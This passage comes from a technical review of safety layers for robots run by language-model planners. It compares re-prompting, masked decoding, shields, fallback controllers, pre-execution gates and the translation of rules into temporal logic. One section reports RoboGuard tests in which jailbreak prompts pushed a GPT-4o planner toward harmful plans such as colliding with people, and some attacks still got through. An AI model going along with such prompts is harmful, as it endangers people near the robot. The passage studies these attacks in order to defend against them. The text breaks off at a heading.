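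Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C with both backtracking and repeated prompting on one open model, but on customer service tasks rather than robot tasks. Backtracking's lead was at most 5.6 percentage points, about half of SELP's lead over Safety Chip on the drone tasks.

In the version without backtracking, the repeated prompts made up 26% of all input tokens on the retail tasks and 39% on the airline tasks. These prompts usually included no reason for a rejection, so the result is weak evidence about explanations like Safety Chip's.

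### Masking grammar errors

*Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) tried both masking and feedback on a related problem. Its models translated an English description into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional solver then worked out the plan. The translation has to state each action's requirements and effects, the starting situation and the goal.

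A translation may have a syntax error, such as a missing parenthesis, that prevents the solver from parsing it. It may also have a semantic error, such as a missing precondition, that causes the solver to find no plan or a wrong one.

Kagitha and colleagues masked every token that would break PDDL's grammar. The resulting files had no syntax errors, but 98% of them had semantic errors. The researchers suspect that the strict grammar suppressed tokens that the model needed to get the meaning right.

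Feedback worked much better. The model revised its translation after receiving error messages from the solver and, in some runs, from a program that checked the finished plan. The best combination of methods reduced Qwen-3 32B's semantic errors on Blocksworld by 47% and its syntax errors by 97%. No technique helped the smaller Qwen-3 8B.

These results also don't fairly compare masking with feedback, because the masking test used an older model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and only Blocksworld, while the revision tests used Qwen-3. Blocksworld was hard for Qwen-3 32B too. With the simplest prompt, it produced a correct translation only 7% of the time, so the older model's 98% error rate with masking is not much worse than the newer model's 93% without it. Kagitha and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

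Their evidence for explanations is also limited. With the same number of model calls, three rounds of revision did about as well as four independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any of the four was correct. This resembles the results of Stechly and colleagues, in which much of the benefit of feedback came from more attempts. In practice, though, someone using independent attempts would need a way to tell which of the four was correct.

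A program can identify both grammar errors and safety violations with certainty from a formal rule, so a decoder can mask both. But a grammar applies only to the text, so it allows "walk to bathroom" whether or not the robot has been in the living room. In this sense a safety violation is closer to a semantic error in PDDL, which the mask used by Kagitha and colleagues couldn't detect. Their poor result with masking is a reason to doubt that grammar checks improve plans, but it is little evidence about SELP.

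Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested both kinds of mask on the same tasks with the same model, Llama 3 8B. They used 342 household tasks in VirtualHome:

| Method | Tasks completed | Plans that the simulator could execute |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Masking for grammar only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Masking for grammar, preconditions and goal | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| The same constraints, weighted by what may follow | 90.7% | 97.7% |

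With only the grammar enforced, the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Masking with the fuller set of constraints completed 81.7% of the tasks. The effect of a mask therefore depends heavily on what the automaton checks.

The weighting in the last row, a simpler version of Meta-Ctrl's usual one, added nine points. SELP's results may understate what constrained decoding can do, because its decoder uses a simple mask like the one in the third row. Yidou-Weng and colleagues didn't test re-prompting with these constraints, which include both the task's goal and the rules for reaching it.

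## What should the robot do when no allowed action is found?

Both methods can fail to find an allowed action. Re-prompting continues until the planner proposes one, so the system needs a limit on the number of attempts. Masking stops when the program has removed every action, because the total probability of the allowed actions, $Z$, is then zero and the decoder can't divide by it to rescale. Wu and colleagues write that SELP's loop will eventually produce a safe action, which assumes that a safe action exists.

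A lower retry limit reduces the number of completed tasks but not safety, provided that the system stops when it reaches the limit. In airline customer-service tests, the software agent in *Soteria* succeeded in 60.0% of tasks with up to eight planning retries. With a limit of three, it averaged 50.8% over five runs and never broke a rule.

A retry limit may not stop the robot if it counts only consecutive failures. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes robot supervisors, programs that select a robot's next skill, with this kind of limit. If the robot logs each failure before trying again, the logging step resets the counter, and the loop can run forever. A limit on all failures since the start of the task would end the loop.

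### Why the robot is stuck

The rules may contradict the task, as when a robot told to "go to toilet" must never enter the bathroom. SELP's automaton covers both the task and the rules, so in this case its initial state is dead, and the program would reject every action at the first step. Safety Chip's automaton contains only the rules, so its monitor would reject the move to the bathroom each time the planner proposed it, until the planner wrote DONE or the attempts ran out.

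Rules can also be consistent with each other but impossible for the robot to follow. In one of the tasks from Wu and colleagues, a drone that has visited the black room must go to the cyan or white room next. If the doors to both are closed, the automaton is still in a live state because it contains no information about doors. A decoder that also checked which rooms the drone could reach would have no allowed action left.

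Sometimes an allowed action exists, but the planner never proposes it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents based on small language models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. One remedy it tests is a decoder that cannot output the exact text of any failed call. SELP's loop avoids the problem in much the same way, as long as the list of actions is short.

A program can distinguish these causes by searching for a path to an accepting state, first in the automaton for the task and the rules, then in the product automaton that also models the robot's movements.

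| Result of the search | Cause | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| No path in the automaton | The rules contradict the task | Tell the user which rules conflict with it |
| A path in the automaton, but none in the product | The robot can't follow the rules from here | Report the obstacle or wait for it to clear |
| A path in the product | The planner hasn't found it | Allow more attempts, or give the planner the path |

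Retrying the same step helps only in the last case. Generating a whole new plan, as Wu and colleagues suggest, can also help if an earlier choice led into the trap and the robot hasn't moved yet.

A household robot may wander between permitted rooms without ever halting, so the system also needs a limit on the number of steps without progress.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is safe if the robot can stay where it is without breaking a rule or endangering anyone. A wheeled robot usually can in the middle of a kitchen, but not in front of an emergency exit. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and it falls if it switches off its motors. A robot holding a hot pan can stand still, but the pan remains dangerous to anyone who approaches. Stopping also leaves any pending duty unmet, such as closing the fridge.

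Designers therefore have to check in advance that the robot can stop safely. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a braking maneuver that engineers verify beforehand for every state in which the robot may operate. This maneuver is always available if the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. The equivalent for a drone would be a landing, so the drone would always have to stay within battery range of a landing place.

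In Zhong and colleagues' design, a stop doesn't have to end the task. If stopping doesn't resolve the problem, the robot backs up to the last state in which it had an allowed action. If that fails too, the system prompts the planner for more proposals with greater variety, and as a last step it asks a person to take over. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot uses each of these steps, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping isn't useful.

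### Aborting the task

Detecting a forbidden action leaves open what the robot should do instead. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, an ICML 2026 position paper, argues for separate monitoring and intervention layers. The simplest intervention is to abort.

Safety Chip aborted in all three of its tests on the Spot robot where the rules contradicted the task. Yang and colleagues give no retry limit and don't say how many rejections came before each abort. The tests also cover an easy case, since Spot can safely stand still indoors.

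SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tries to abort unsafe commands before the robot starts, so that it doesn't have to stop while holding something hot. A language model lists the possible hazards of a command, such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template based on a safety standard for personal-care robots. Fixed rules then decide whether to accept the command, reject it or ask for more information.

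If SafeGate accepts a command, it compiles the templates into a contract with three parts:

- **Invariants** must hold throughout the task. For the coffee, one might be that the cup stays upright.
- **Guards** must hold before a particular action. The daughter might have to be seated before the robot hands her the cup.
- **Abort conditions** stop the robot immediately. One might be that a small child comes within a meter of the cup.

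A program checks the plan against the contract. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the task. During execution, it checks guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions both before and after.

The main test used 230 commands that experts had labeled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The comparison included SELP and two language models told to make the same three-way decision.

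| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (with GPT-4o) | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP (with GPT-4o) | 85.5% | 26.0% | Not possible |

SafeGate uses GPT-4o, and its main advantage over GPT-4o alone was that it accepted far more safe commands. GPT-4o alone asked for more information in response to 48.2% of safe commands, compared with 4.8% for SafeGate. But SafeGate was also much less likely to ask about ambiguous commands, for which asking was the correct response. The comparison with SELP is less informative because SELP takes its rules from the command, so it has nothing to enforce when a dangerous command contains no rule.

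SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulated home. Since all 30 were hazardous, a system that refused everything would have done equally well.

None of these figures measures how well the invariants, guards or abort conditions work during execution. The paper's only evidence on those is a qualitative report of trials on a real robot. The design is also a poor fit for robots that can't safely stop, because the monitor rejects every action after a halt. For example, a robot that halts with a hot pan in its gripper can't put it down.

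### Handing over to a simpler controller

Some systems take a default action when the planner fails. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a language model chooses actions from a fixed menu. If its answer matches none of them, the program asks once more at temperature zero, then takes the default if that answer doesn't match either. In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the default is to listen. This works because listening is always harmless. A drone has no single action that is always harmless, because the right way to land depends on where it is.

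The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a whole controller as the fallback. A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the robot, and a switch gives control to a second controller when necessary. The second controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Let $R$ be the set of situations from which that controller can keep the robot safe from then on. If $T(s,a)$ is the situation that results from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the switch applies this rule:

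$$\text{allow } a \text{ if } T(s,a) \in R; \quad \text{otherwise use the simple controller.}$$

If the robot starts in $R$, it stays in $R$, because every allowed action ends in $R$ by definition and the simple controller's actions also keep it there. The robot therefore always has a safe next action, even if the planner never proposes one.

In a kitchen, the simple controller might put a hot pan on the nearest heatproof surface. The switch would then let the robot lift the pan only while a free surface was within reach. No household rule forbids lifting the pan when every surface is full, but the robot would then have no safe way to end the task.

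Zhong and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a related method for learned controllers. It switches to a backup policy whenever it can't certify that the robot could recover from the proposed action.

A weak backup makes $R$ small, so the switch intervenes more often than the rules require. Yüksel and Aksaray saw a similar effect when they used a second controller to decide which movements were acceptable. Fallback actions can also reduce task completion. In the SafeDec navigation tests, the average completion rate was 2.6 percentage points lower with a fixed fallback than with masking.

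### Replacing the plan

A simple controller takes over without trying to finish the task. RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon, is meant to keep as much of the original plan as the rules allow. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in 2026, give this procedure:

1. Translate the planner's complete plan into a sequence of propositions, such as `goto(region_1)`.
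2. Compile the safety rules into an automaton.
3. Run the sequence through the automaton.
4. If the last state is accepting, return the plan. Otherwise, return the safety specification in its place.

Ravichandran and colleagues based this on an existing method for finding the plan that departs least from conflicting requirements. But their simplified version can only keep or drop the whole plan. If nine of a plan's ten steps are harmless and one breaks a rule, the procedure drops all ten.

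The safety specification is also a formula, so another program has to find movements that satisfy it, and the paper doesn't explain how. If the formula contains only prohibitions, such as "never go to the construction area", the robot can satisfy it by standing still, so replacing the plan may just mean stopping the robot.

#### Checking only the last state

RoboGuard's test checks only the automaton state in which the plan ends. This is enough to detect a violated prohibition if no transition leads out of the violating state. In a correctly compiled automaton for "never go to the construction area", entering the area leads to a dead state, so any plan that enters the area also ends in that state.

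Suppose instead that the automaton has two states, "outside" and "inside" the construction area, and returns to "outside" when the robot leaves. A plan that crosses the area to reach a parking lot would end in an accepting state and pass the test. The program would have to check every state along the way to catch it.

A rule that imposes a duty needs states that the robot can enter and later leave. For places that the robot must not block, RoboGuard's instructions for writing rules suggest the form G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)). Like the fridge rule, this lets the robot enter as long as it leaves later, so a plan that has the robot stand in an emergency exit can still end in an accepting state and pass the check. If something interrupts the robot there, it may stay in the exit.

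#### Results under adversarial prompts

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, using prompts intended to get around the model's own refusals. They ran 210 trials of each method of attack, covering seven types of harmful request, such as colliding with a person or blocking an exit, with ten wordings of each request in three simulated environments.

| Type of prompt | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans executed with RoboGuard |
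|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The planner completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. Across 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, the prepared attack succeeded in every trial without RoboGuard and in none with it. The failures in simulation occurred because the rules, which a language model writes for each environment, were missing or inadequate.

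This is strong evidence that RoboGuard blocks harmful plans, but it is little evidence about the quality of the replacements. The right response to these requests was to refuse, so stopping the robot would have counted as a success. The safe tasks were simple, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit, and their plans probably needed no replacement. A better test of the replacement step would use a legitimate task, like the book delivery, for which the planner's first plan breaks a rule.

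### A shield that always has an answer

A shield is a program that, at each step, passes on an allowed action or replaces a forbidden one. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem and colleagues formally defined the problem of building one automatically from a set of rules. They tested their method on hardware designs and common patterns of LTL rules. They expected it to scale well because a complex system usually has only a few critical rules.

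The construction treats the robot's situation as a game. At each step the environment makes a move, such as making the ground slippery, and the shield has to respond with an action. A program works out beforehand which states are safe against every possible move:

1. Start with all the states in which the robot has broken no rule.
2. Remove a state if the environment has a move after which no action leads to a remaining state.
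3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The result is the largest set $W$ of unviolated states for which

$$q \in W \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every move } e \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(q,e,a) \in W.$$

If the robot starts in $W$, the shield can always respond with an action that keeps it there. The dead-state test is weaker because it requires only one sequence of events that ends well, even if that sequence depends on the environment behaving favorably. This procedure covers prohibitions, but duties need an additional check that the robot eventually fulfills them.

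Suppose a robot may not exceed speed 3 on slippery ground and can slow down by at most 2 per step. If the ground could become slippery at any time, the robot must never exceed speed 5, even on dry ground. A monitor that checked only the current rule would allow speed 10 on dry ground. If the ground then became slippery, the robot would have no allowed action.

#### A language-controlled quadruped

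Rodríguez and Sánchez built such a shield for a simulated four-legged robot in *SafeTap*, a paper for the KR 2026 conference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that specify the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed and other settings. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope and the battery level. The example rules include the following:

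- On slippery ground, keep to speed 3 or below, on a scale from 0 to 15.
- Don't gallop when the slope is above level 8.
- Don't jump when the battery is below level 2.
- After a speed above 10, eventually slow down to 5 or less.

At each step, the shield reads the sensors and the proposed action. If the action would lead to an unsafe state, the shield replaces it using a function that the program constructed in advance. In one example, the command is to gallop forward quickly on slippery ground, and the shield changes this to a trot at moderate speed. The construction guarantees that the replacement is allowed, but not that it is the closest allowed action to the original.

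Rodríguez and Sánchez could have generated a complete controller in the same way, but they considered terrain and leg contact too complex for a small formal model. They left the choice of movement to a person or a language model and used the shield only for corrections.

Four versions of the robot each ran through 120 scenarios, with 20 seconds of simulated movement per scenario. The table gives total violations across the four versions.

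| Source of the commands | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

A correctly built shield should produce these zeros, since the simulation follows the same formal model. The shield's effect on the robot's movement is more informative. In separate tests with odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield reduced the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. Its average intervention rate was about 7%. If that is a share of control steps, the shield intervened about 70 times per run, although the robot without a shield averaged less than one violation per run. The shield may have acted early, as in the example with slippery ground, or the researchers may have counted a long violation only once.

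The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, well within the robot's limit of 20 milliseconds. Rodríguez and Sánchez also report that the language model's translation took 3.6 milliseconds on average. That looks too fast for a hosted model of this size, so a real robot might not be able to call the model at every step. It could still run the shield at every step and keep following the latest command between calls to the model.

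A shield can also work with re-prompting. In longer runs, Rodríguez and Sánchez gave the planner an explanation after each correction, and repeated unsafe proposals fell by 59%. The robot didn't have to wait for the planner to find a better action, because the shield had already supplied an allowed one.

An allowed action may not help with the task. If the rules contradict the task, a shield keeps the robot safe but the robot can't complete the task, so the system still needs a way to give up and tell the user.

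Some rules have no shield. For example, no program can guarantee that a robot will never be in the same room as the cat if the cat can follow it through every door. The designers would discover this when they tried to construct the shield, before the robot moved, and would then have to relax the rule or add an assumption about the environment. Rodríguez and Sánchez assume, for instance, that slopes change by at most two levels per step, so the guarantee does not apply on ground that changes more sharply.

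## What if the rule or the robot's picture of the world is wrong?

Re-prompting and constrained decoding rely on the same automaton. It has two inputs, a formula and a prediction of which propositions each action will make true, and an error in either one affects both methods. If the formula is wrong, the mask used in constrained decoding removes actions it should keep, and the error message used in re-prompting steers the planner away from the right ones. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that if a robot misinterprets the goal, the scene or the constraints at the start, its later checks apply to the wrong task.

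Such errors can arise when a program mistranslates a rule from English, when nobody writes down a rule the robot needs, or when a proposition has the wrong truth value.

### How Safety Chip translates a rule

Safety Chip translates each rule separately, in three stages:

1. A language model copies out the words that refer to objects or places. In "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", these are "pie", "fish" and "fridge".
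2. A program matches each of these words to an object in its database. It represents the words and the object names as vectors and looks for similar ones.
3. A language model translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C), and the program then puts the object names back.

The letters let the model learn a pattern from one example and apply it to any objects. The prompt for the third stage contains 21 solved examples, and the model needs no further training.

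The second stage can go wrong even when the pattern is right. Yang and colleagues' final formula for this example sensibly replaces "fish" with "salmon", but it also replaces "fridge" with "freezer". This may be harmless if the home has only one of the two. In a home with both, the robot could put the fish in the fridge, as the householder asked, and the monitor would still stop it from touching the pie. Every phrase also has a closest match, even if the object is missing from the database, so the program needs a minimum similarity below which it reports no match.

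### A rule the wrong way round

One of the solved examples in the prompt appears to be wrong. It translates "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" as ¬is_grabbed(A) W agent_at(B), which forbids the robot from picking up A until it has been to B. The correct formula is ¬agent_at(B) W is_grabbed(A). The prompt gives that formula for its next example, "pick up A before going to B".

Suppose A is a key and B is the garage. The reversed formula gives the wrong answer for every plan in which the robot does either thing:

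| Plan | Rule in English | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the garage without the key | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Go to the garage, then pick up the key | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Pick up the key, then go to the garage | Allowed | Forbidden at the first step |
| Pick up the key and stay in the house | Allowed | Forbidden |

Once the robot enters the garage without the key, the reversed formula is permanently satisfied, so the monitor has nothing left to enforce.

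If the planner sensibly proposed picking up the key, SELP's loop would reject that action and have the planner sample another, perhaps walking to the garage. With re-prompting, GPT-4 would have to explain why picking up the key breaks a rule that, in English, requires it. The explanation would probably make little sense, but someone reading the log might notice the contradiction. From a log of masked actions, they would learn only that the program had rejected picking up the key.

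One wrong example in 21 doesn't mean the translator reverses every rule of this kind. In the book delivery, the formula correctly requires the robot to turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book.

Another example in the prompt is wrong only in some homes. It translates "don't turn on A" as G ¬is_switchedon(A), which requires A to be off at every moment. If A is a lamp that someone has left on, the formula is already false when the robot starts, so the automaton goes straight to a dead state and the monitor rejects everything. A better formula would be G (¬is_switchedon(A) → X ¬is_switchedon(A)), which requires only that a lamp that is off stays off. The X would need to be replaced by "weak next" so that the plan can end.

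### Asking an expert to check

Yang and colleagues have people who know LTL check each formula before the monitor uses it. They argue that checking a formula is easier and more reliable than writing one. Their 100% safety rates in VirtualHome depend on this check. With unchecked formulas, the rates were 84% and 94%.

Experts can misread formulas too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about LTL, found that translating from English into LTL was "fraught with errors". One misconception is to read U as W. The study's example is the answer (x U y) ∧ F y, which is correct but redundant, because x U y already requires y. A checker with the same misconception could approve U for "living room before bathroom" when the householder meant W.

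Some formulas are also hard to read. The one for "you can visit hallway at most three times" mentions the hallway 13 times.

Most household users can't read LTL, and Yang and colleagues leave a dialogue system for untrained users to future work. A simple version could show the user short plans like those in the garage table and ask which ones the robot should be allowed to carry out. Any answer that differed from the automaton's result would reveal a mistake in the formula without the user having to read it.

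### Voting on the translation

SELP replaces the expert with a vote over sampled formulas. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas. For each new command, a language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases, and the trained Code Llama samples ten formulas from each. The program Spot then sorts the 200 formulas into logically equivalent groups, so ¬F p and G ¬p would count as the same answer, and SELP takes its answer from the largest group.

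They measured the share of correct translations with and without the vote on their own two datasets and on two older ones that other researchers had collected from volunteers or paid workers:

| Dataset | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Tabletop manipulation | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| OSM (navigation commands) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% |

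The vote removed about five in six errors on the drone tasks and about three in five on the tabletop tasks. Lang2LTL, the earlier translator that Safety Chip's three stages are modeled on, got 94.0% right on OSM but only 10.8% on the drone tasks, even after Wu and colleagues retrained it with SELP's base model. High accuracy on simple commands is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on complex ones.

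Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can give high confidence if the translator is right more than half the time. That is true if the votes are independent. With 200 independent votes that are each right 60% of the time, the correct formula would miss a majority for only about one command in 400. At 88.4%, it would practically never miss. But the vote was wrong for 2.0% of the drone tasks and 4.8% of the tabletop tasks, so the translator's errors can't be independent.

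A translator that averages 87.5% accuracy could still be wrong most of the time on some commands. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on 90 commands out of 100, but only 20% of the time on the other ten, which contain a phrase it usually misreads in the same way. The vote gets the 90 commands right and the ten wrong, and taking more samples makes failure on those ten more certain.

With enough samples, what matters is whether, for each command,

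$$P(\text{correct formula} \mid \text{command}) > P(\text{most common wrong formula} \mid \text{command}).$$

A translator can meet this condition with less than 50% accuracy if its mistakes all differ. It can also fail to meet it despite high average accuracy if it repeats the same mistake on certain commands.

The paraphrases are meant to make the mistakes differ. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the command is to visit B in the step right after A. One of three paraphrases drops the word "next" and leads to a formula that allows any delay, but the other two outvote it. If most of the paraphrases had dropped the word, the weaker rule would have won. All ten formulas from one paraphrase also share its mistakes, so 200 formulas provide much less evidence than 200 independent votes.

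*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between translations indicates that they are correct, using a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model was given 20 solved examples and translated each English instruction into STL five times. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when they disagreed and still wrong 37.5% of the time when they agreed, compared with about 48% overall.

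Those error rates may be overstated, because the benchmark counts a formula as wrong unless it is equivalent to a reference formula, and 114 of its instructions have conflicting references. Even so, the results show that a model can consistently produce the same wrong translation.

### Translators that can decline

Since agreement misses many errors, Wang and colleagues combine it with a second test. A language model translates the formula back into English, and another judges whether this English version matches the original instruction. For STL, the combined score ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for agreement alone and 50% for guessing.

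The system uses this score to accept or decline each translation. The user sets a limit on the share of all instructions that lead to an accepted wrong formula, and the system uses instructions with known answers to choose a score threshold that meets this limit. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. On LTL, where GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time, no threshold could meet the limit, so the system declined every translation.

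The limit applies to wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, so their share of accepted formulas can be higher. If 34.7% of instructions lead to an accepted formula and 10% lead to an accepted wrong one, then 29% of the formulas the robot would run on are wrong. The system did better with a fine-tuned translator for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations. It accepted 88.9% of translations under the same limit, so at most about 11% of those would be wrong.

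The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the worst mismatch that Wang and colleagues tested, the threshold was set on complex instructions, and the risk reached 15.1% on moderately complex ones. A filter for unusual instructions didn't detect the change. With a threshold set on moderately complex instructions and applied to complex ones, the filter reduced the risk from 12.3% to 7.6%.

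Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, ask for help instead of declining. Their system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time:

1. It samples several answers from a language model and keeps those that appear often enough. Examples with known answers determine how often that is.
2. If one candidate remains, the system adds it to the formula.
3. If several remain, it asks a second model and keeps only the candidates that both models support.
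4. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

The user sets a target success rate. In one test, the system translated 99% of instructions correctly with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. In another comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The user has to recognize the right answer, or notice that it is missing and stop the translation. Someone who can't tell F from X might choose wrongly, and the guarantee doesn't account for that mistake. A 99% success rate also applies to each instruction separately. If a home has ten rules and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten formulas are correct is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

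### Rules that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect translator can't produce a rule for a hazard the householder never mentions. "Don't hurt anyone" covers most of what people want from a robot, but it names no object or place that an automaton could check.

RoboGuard uses a separate language model to turn general rules into specific ones. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The model also receives a description of the robot's functions and a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far. For each rule, it reasons about how the rule applies to the map and writes a formula. A program then joins the formulas. The model isn't given the user's request, so a malicious prompt can't make it drop a rule.

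The reasoning matters a great deal. In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure its effect, Ravichandran and colleagues had the model write its formulas with and without reasoning first. They also varied its temperature. The figures are the share of attacks that led to an unsafe plan in simulated versions of an office building:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
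| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% | 25.7% |

Without reasoning, the model left out some rules and got others wrong. Even with reasoning, it sometimes missed rules about time or failed to recognize hazards that depend on context, such as a hammer that someone could use as a weapon.

Zhan and colleagues derive rules from a scene without using a language model. Human experts label object types with properties such as "liquid", "dangerous appliance" or "sophisticated electronics". Other experts write rule templates, such as "a dangerous appliance must eventually be turned off". A program then fills the templates with the objects in the scene, so a kitchen with a stove and a washing machine gets one such rule for each.

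Using experts' templates is more predictable than asking a model, but it covers only the hazards the experts thought of. Templates that make sense separately can also cause problems together. For example, one template requires a saucepan to be on the stove right after the stove comes on, and another requires the same of a coffee pot. If a program applied both in the same kitchen, the robot couldn't heat the saucepan without also putting the coffee pot on the stove.

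### Do models understand the rules they are given?

Zhan and colleagues used their template rules to test how well language models translate a rule from English into a logical formula, the step that comes after a hazard has been identified. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the experts'. GPT-5.5 got 71.4% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.4%. Neither model made any grammatical errors in its formulas, so a program that checked only the grammar would have accepted all the wrong ones.

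An earlier set of models shows where the difficulty lies:

| Model | All rules | Rules about forbidden states | Rules about order and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% |

The models handled the time operators almost perfectly but struggled with prohibitions that apply only under some condition, such as keeping paper away from a stove that is on. Zhan and colleagues explain that the model has to identify the condition, attach it to the right objects and keep it in force as the situation changes.

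Some of these failures may be differences of convention. GPT-5 translated nearly every ordering rule correctly, yet oddly failed on nearly two thirds of the rules that involve no order. It may have consistently used a reasonable formula that differed from the experts'. This difference could still matter for a monitor, because the automaton enforces the formula it is given. Voting wouldn't fix a consistent difference.

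A language model could judge the robot's behavior directly, without the translation, but Zhan and colleagues found that this worked badly. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labeled 95% of the safe runs but got nearly 83% of the unsafe ones wrong, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part.

In one case, a robot had to heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal spoon. The planner revised its plan three times with the judge's feedback and never removed the spoon. With feedback from a formula that forbids the microwave from being on while metal is inside, it removed the spoon on the second attempt. The checker could apply the formula because the simulator's data included the spoon's location.

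### When a proposition has the wrong value

A real robot has to discover the spoon itself. In the monitor's check, $q' = \delta(q, L(T(s,a)))$, either the predicted effect $T$ or the list of true propositions $L$ can be wrong.

Suppose the robot pushes the fridge door but leaves it slightly open. If $T$ predicts that the push closes the door, the monitor accepts DONE anyway. In the book delivery, the monitor treated touching the coffee machine as switching it on. If the machine had been unplugged, the robot would have gone on to break the coffee-machine rule, and the monitor would have recorded a safe run.

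The monitor can check the result after each action and update the automaton with what the robot observed instead of what $T$ predicted. This would detect the open fridge if the camera could see the gap. If an action violates a prohibition, the check comes too late to prevent that violation, but it can prevent the next one.

A brief error in $L$ can have a lasting effect because the automaton's state preserves it. Suppose the robot must visit the living room before the bathroom, and its software briefly labels the hallway as the living room. The automaton records the visit and allows the robot into the bathroom for the rest of the plan, even if the software corrects the label a second later. If this error has an independent 1% chance of occurring at each moment, the chance of at least one error in 60 moments is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

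The opposite mistake, a false detection, can stop the robot completely. Under the rule "never pick up the phone", a single false detection of a phone in the gripper puts the automaton in a dead state, and the monitor rejects every later action.

Requiring several detections in a row helps with random errors, but not if the software always mistakes a remote control for a phone. Similarly, voting doesn't help if a translator always misreads the same phrase.

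A more cautious monitor could track a set of possible automaton states. If the robot was unsure whether it had seen the living room, the monitor would keep both the "visited" and "not visited" states and allow an action only if it was acceptable from both. The robot couldn't enter the bathroom until it had confirmed the living room visit. But if the robot had poor vision, the monitor would block many of its actions.

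The experiments with re-prompting and constrained decoding give little evidence of how often such errors occur. Yang and colleagues took the propositions from the simulator in VirtualHome and left neural networks that estimate truth values to future work. Wu and colleagues also left vision to future work. SafeDec's noise test added small errors to the robot's motion, which is a different problem from failing to recognize an object.

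RoboGuard works from a map that a real robot builds with its camera and laser scanner. In one trial, Ravichandran and colleagues had an attacker tell the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a rule against going there and blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have generated the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard requires an accurate map and warn that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures.

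Kim and colleagues describe intervention based on a robot's own uncertainty as immature. They also warn that propositions can be too crude. For example, a cluttered shelf may count as "reachable" even though the arm has no clear path to it. The planner can then keep producing valid plans that the motion software rejects.

Safety also looks worse when tests include movement. Zhan and colleagues found that 86.9% of GPT-5.5's plans in VirtualHome were both successful and safe, compared with 51.7% of its runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics. The tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't directly measure execution errors, but Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the unsafe behavior to poorly chosen coordinates and to controllers with no safety checks of their own.

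### What "100% safe" covers

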